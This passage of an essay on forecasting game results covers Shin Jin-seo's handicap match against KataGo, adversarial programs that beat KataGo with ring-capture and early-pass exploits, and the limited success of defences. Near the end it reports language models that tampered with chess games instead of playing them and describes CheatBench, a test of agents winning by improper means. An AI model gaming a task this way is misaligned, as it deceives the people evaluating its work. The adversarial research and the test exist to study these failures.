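The estimate also did not account for surprise. With its second move in game 1, KataGo approached Shin's corner stone from an unusual distance. Segye Ilbo's *신진서, 인공지능과 접바둑서 흑 불계패* reports that Hong Min-pyo, the national team's coach, called it a move he had never seen in his life while commentating on television. Shin thought the move might have lost KataGo about a point, but said that it made a month of preparation useless and that he never managed to play the game he wanted. An engine that assumes equally strong play on both sides would include the lost point in its estimate, but would not model how the surprise affected Shin's play.

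Shin kept his lead until the middle of the game. He made a slip at move 90, and twelve moves later tried to surround a large group of white stones in the centre. The group escaped, and the chance of winning shown for him on the screen collapsed.

To score the 99% over the match, one can take it as a forecast of a win for Shin in each game. The loss has a penalty of 0.99² = 0.9801 and each win a penalty of 0.01² = 0.0001, so the Brier score is

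(0.9801 + 0.0001 + 0.0001)/3 ≈ 0.33

A forecaster who said 50% every time would have scored 0.25. One who said 67% every time would have scored 0.22, but nobody could have known before the match that 67% was the best constant forecast.

This comparison depends heavily on game 1. If Shin had won it too, the 99% forecast would have scored 0.0001 and looked almost perfect. The next table shows how likely his actual result was for different true chances of winning, assuming the chance stayed the same in every game.

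| Shin's true chance in each game | Chance of exactly two wins in three |
|---|---|
| 30% | 19% |
| 50% | 38% |
| 67% | 44% |
| 85% | 33% |
| 99% | 3% |

The result makes 99% look doubtful but hardly distinguishes 30% from 85%. Estimating Shin's winning chance to within ten percentage points would take about a hundred games, and he would have to play the same way throughout. But he changed his opening after losing game 1 and again in game 3.

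Shin's early practice record is stronger evidence against the 99% estimate. He had not won any practice games with two stones before the invitation, and a player with a true 99% chance of winning loses two games in a row only once in 10,000 attempts. A forecaster who knew his record could have rejected the estimate before the match began.

The match also gave little evidence of how a rematch would go. Shin told Seoul Shinmun (*역시 ‘신공지능’! 최강 바둑 인공지능 꺾었다*, 2026) that after losing game 1, he had thought even one win might be difficult. After winning the match, he said he still could not confidently say that he would consistently beat KataGo with two stones.

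Shin thought KataGo's perfection might be a weakness, because it did not take desperate risks when it was behind. He told the Kyunghyang Shinmun that people, by contrast, sometimes choose a worse move because it gives the opponent more chances to go wrong. His explanation fits game 3, in which KataGo allowed a quiet game that it was losing. It fits game 1 less well, since KataGo's second move there did give its opponent more chances to go wrong, whether or not the program was set up to do so.

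### An opponent trained to beat KataGo

Shin needed two extra stones to beat KataGo with strong play, although researchers had found years earlier that it could be beaten in even games with bad play.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program, the adversary, to beat one particular version of KataGo. It played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. An ordinary engine's search models the opponent as playing the way the engine does, but the adversary used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, so that it could search for moves that would work against this opponent.

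The first adversary exploited the rule that a game of Go ends when both players pass. It created positions in which KataGo passed too early and lost on points. This worked in 99.9% of games against KataGo's network without search. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing while it could still change the outcome, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games in the next test.

The researchers then trained a new adversary against the corrected version of KataGo, and it found a more serious weakness. It led KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones around a small group of the adversary's stones, then surrounded the ring from outside and captured it. A beginner can learn to see this danger, but KataGo usually failed to respond until it was too late to save the ring.

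The adversary also beat KataGo without the correction. A visit is roughly one simulated line of play in the tree search.

| KataGo's search before each move | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 97% |
| 1 million visits | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than any person at 4,096 visits. At 10 million visits, it may need more than an hour per move on a good home computer. The last two figures come from only 50 games each, but they show that even a very large search reduced the problem without eliminating it. A search can correct the network's mistaken evaluation once it reaches the capture, but by then the ring may already be lost.

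People could exploit the weakness too. Kellin Pelrine, an amateur player on the research team, learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help by studying the adversary's games. On a public Go server, he won more than 90% of his games against a highly ranked KataGo program unconnected with the team. He even won after giving it nine handicap stones, an advantage with which a professional would be practically certain to beat anyone. Other players later used the same method against several leading Go programs.

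### Why KataGo's estimate stayed at 99%

KataGo forecast these results no better than people did. In a typical game, its estimated chance of winning stayed above 99% until shortly before the end. The estimate often fell sharply only one move before the adversary captured the ring.

AlphaGo had made a milder mistake of this kind in game 4 against Lee Sedol. Demis Hassabis reported at the time that AlphaGo's estimate of its chances of winning was still around 70% after Lee's move 78 and fell sharply only at move 87.

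KataGo learned to estimate results from games against itself, and such rings presumably decided few of them. An engine trained this way can give accurate probabilities for those games and still be badly wrong about rings. Suppose that one self-play game in 10,000 contained a dangerous ring, and that KataGo put its chance of winning that game at 99% when it should have been 5%. This would raise its average forecast across all the games by less than 0.01 percentage points, which an ordinary calibration check would not detect. But the adversary creates such a position in nearly every game it plays, so KataGo's estimate is wrong in nearly all of them.

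Shin's 99% and KataGo's own figure were both based on the assumption that the opponent would play like the engine. Shin's figure was too high for a person because he plays less accurately than KataGo. Replacing him with an engine of KataGo's strength would correct that forecast but not KataGo's own, which was wrong about the position.

### Attempts to remove the weakness

In December 2022, the KataGo project began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with such rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning, except in a small share of games in which KataGo hardly searched. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved KataGo, and the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different ring.

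In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence and two others more thoroughly. For the first of the other two, they trained KataGo and an adversary against each other for nine rounds, so that KataGo met a new version of the attack each time. For the second, they replaced KataGo's type of network, which processes the board through small neighbourhoods of points, with a transformer. KataGo's developer had suggested that the original type might learn a local rule for judging whether a group was safe, and that this rule then failed on large rings.

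Each defence worked against the attacks for which the researchers or the KataGo project had prepared it. Newly trained adversaries then achieved these results:

| Defended program | Search per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 visits | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 visits | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 visits | 56% |
| After nine rounds of training | 512 visits | 81% |
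| After nine rounds of training | 65,536 visits | 42% |
| Transformer network | 65,536 visits | 78% |

The adversary that won 91% of its games led KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, in a place where a rule against repeating positions then prevented KataGo from taking a stone back. All the other adversaries captured rings, but of different shapes. The same precaution works against every shape, so the variations make little difference to a human player, but the defended networks apparently did not learn the general idea.

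The defences gave some protection. The adversary that won 81% of games after the nine rounds won only 4% when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits. Beating the defended program when it searched more deeply took another adversary with much more training. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against a known attack took little computation compared with finding a new one. They think a Go program might become secure if it trained on a large enough variety of attacks.

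It is uncertain how vulnerable the KataGo networks of 2025 and 2026 are. Low win rates for the old adversaries would be little evidence that the networks are safe, because every defended network had held off the old adversaries before a new one beat it. KataGo's move to transformers in August 2026 doesn't guarantee that the weakness is gone, since Tseng's transformer had it too. Shin's match doesn't help answer the question, because he won by taking territory and fighting in the ordinary way.

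### What a rating leaves out

A forecaster who relied on ratings would have been extremely confident that KataGo would beat the adversary, because KataGo beats professionals and the adversary loses to most amateurs.

Elo ratings cannot correctly forecast all three pairings when an adversary usually beats KataGo, KataGo usually beats an amateur, and the amateur usually beats the adversary. At 4,096 visits, the adversary won about 36 games for every one it lost to KataGo. Suppose KataGo wins 99 games for every one it loses to a particular amateur. The Elo formula multiplies the two ratios and predicts that the adversary will beat the amateur about 3,600 times for every loss, but the amateur is actually the favourite.

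Circles of this kind are familiar from games like rock-paper-scissors. Earlier research had suggested that they become rarer in games such as Go as players improve, because a strong player can handle many styles. That may still be true of players who have learned to play Go well in general, but the adversary was rewarded only for beating one opponent.

A player's rating summarises results against the opponents that player has met. KataGo's rating remains a good basis for forecasting its next game against a professional who plays normally. The forecast should change if the opponent has studied the ring attack, even if the opponent's rating has stayed the same. The researchers therefore changed the probabilities for some games by publishing the method, without making either player stronger in general.

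A forecaster needs to know only whether an opponent might use a weakness, not whether it was found fairly. The adversary found KataGo's weakness by training against a copy of the program and consulting its network, but Pelrine had no access to the network during his games. He also used the attack to beat Leela Zero, a different Go program, so keeping a program secret would not have been a reliable protection.

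### Language models at the chessboard

Stockfish and KataGo have long records in their own games. A general-purpose language model, which learns mainly by predicting text, may have a long record on many other tasks but none in the game in question, so forecasters are tempted to infer its strength from its other abilities.

A model's ability in other fields can be a misleading guide to its strength at chess. In 2025, models on Kaggle Game Arena, a platform where AI models play games against one another, left pieces where they could be taken and attempted illegal chess moves, even though they could write working computer programs. Hofstadter made the opposite mistake when he expected a champion chess program to have general intelligence.

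A chess player has to keep exact track of the position for the whole game. If an illegal move forfeits the game, a model that produces a legal move 99% of the time would complete 40 moves only 67% of the time, however good its ideas were. GPT-3.5 was fairly good at predicting human moves, but that is not enough to play well, because a program that plays the most common human move will repeat common human mistakes.

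Results from 2025 are a weak basis for forecasting how a model released in 2026 will play, for the same reason that the October games misled Lee Sedol. A league of language models also only ranks them against each other. To predict how one would do against a club player or Stockfish, a forecaster needs games against similar opponents.

In 2025, researchers found that some language models told to win at chess tampered with the game instead of playing it. This breaks the assumption that a program acts only on the board. *CheatBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents achieve their goals by improper means, includes thirty hard chess puzzles against Stockfish and twenty Go positions against KataGo. The agent starts from a favourable position and has sixty minutes. It can make moves, open files and send requests to other software, but the designers disabled web browsing and shell commands. They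 do not explicitly forbid help from an engine, but they expect an honest agent to rely on its own play.

The agent may also restart the game six times, which allows seven attempts. If it had a 20% chance of winning each attempt by its own play and had time for all seven, it would win at least once 79% of the time. A forecaster who knew its exact playing strength but not the number of restarts would predict 20%. If the agent found a way to get its moves from a strong engine, even 79% would be too low.
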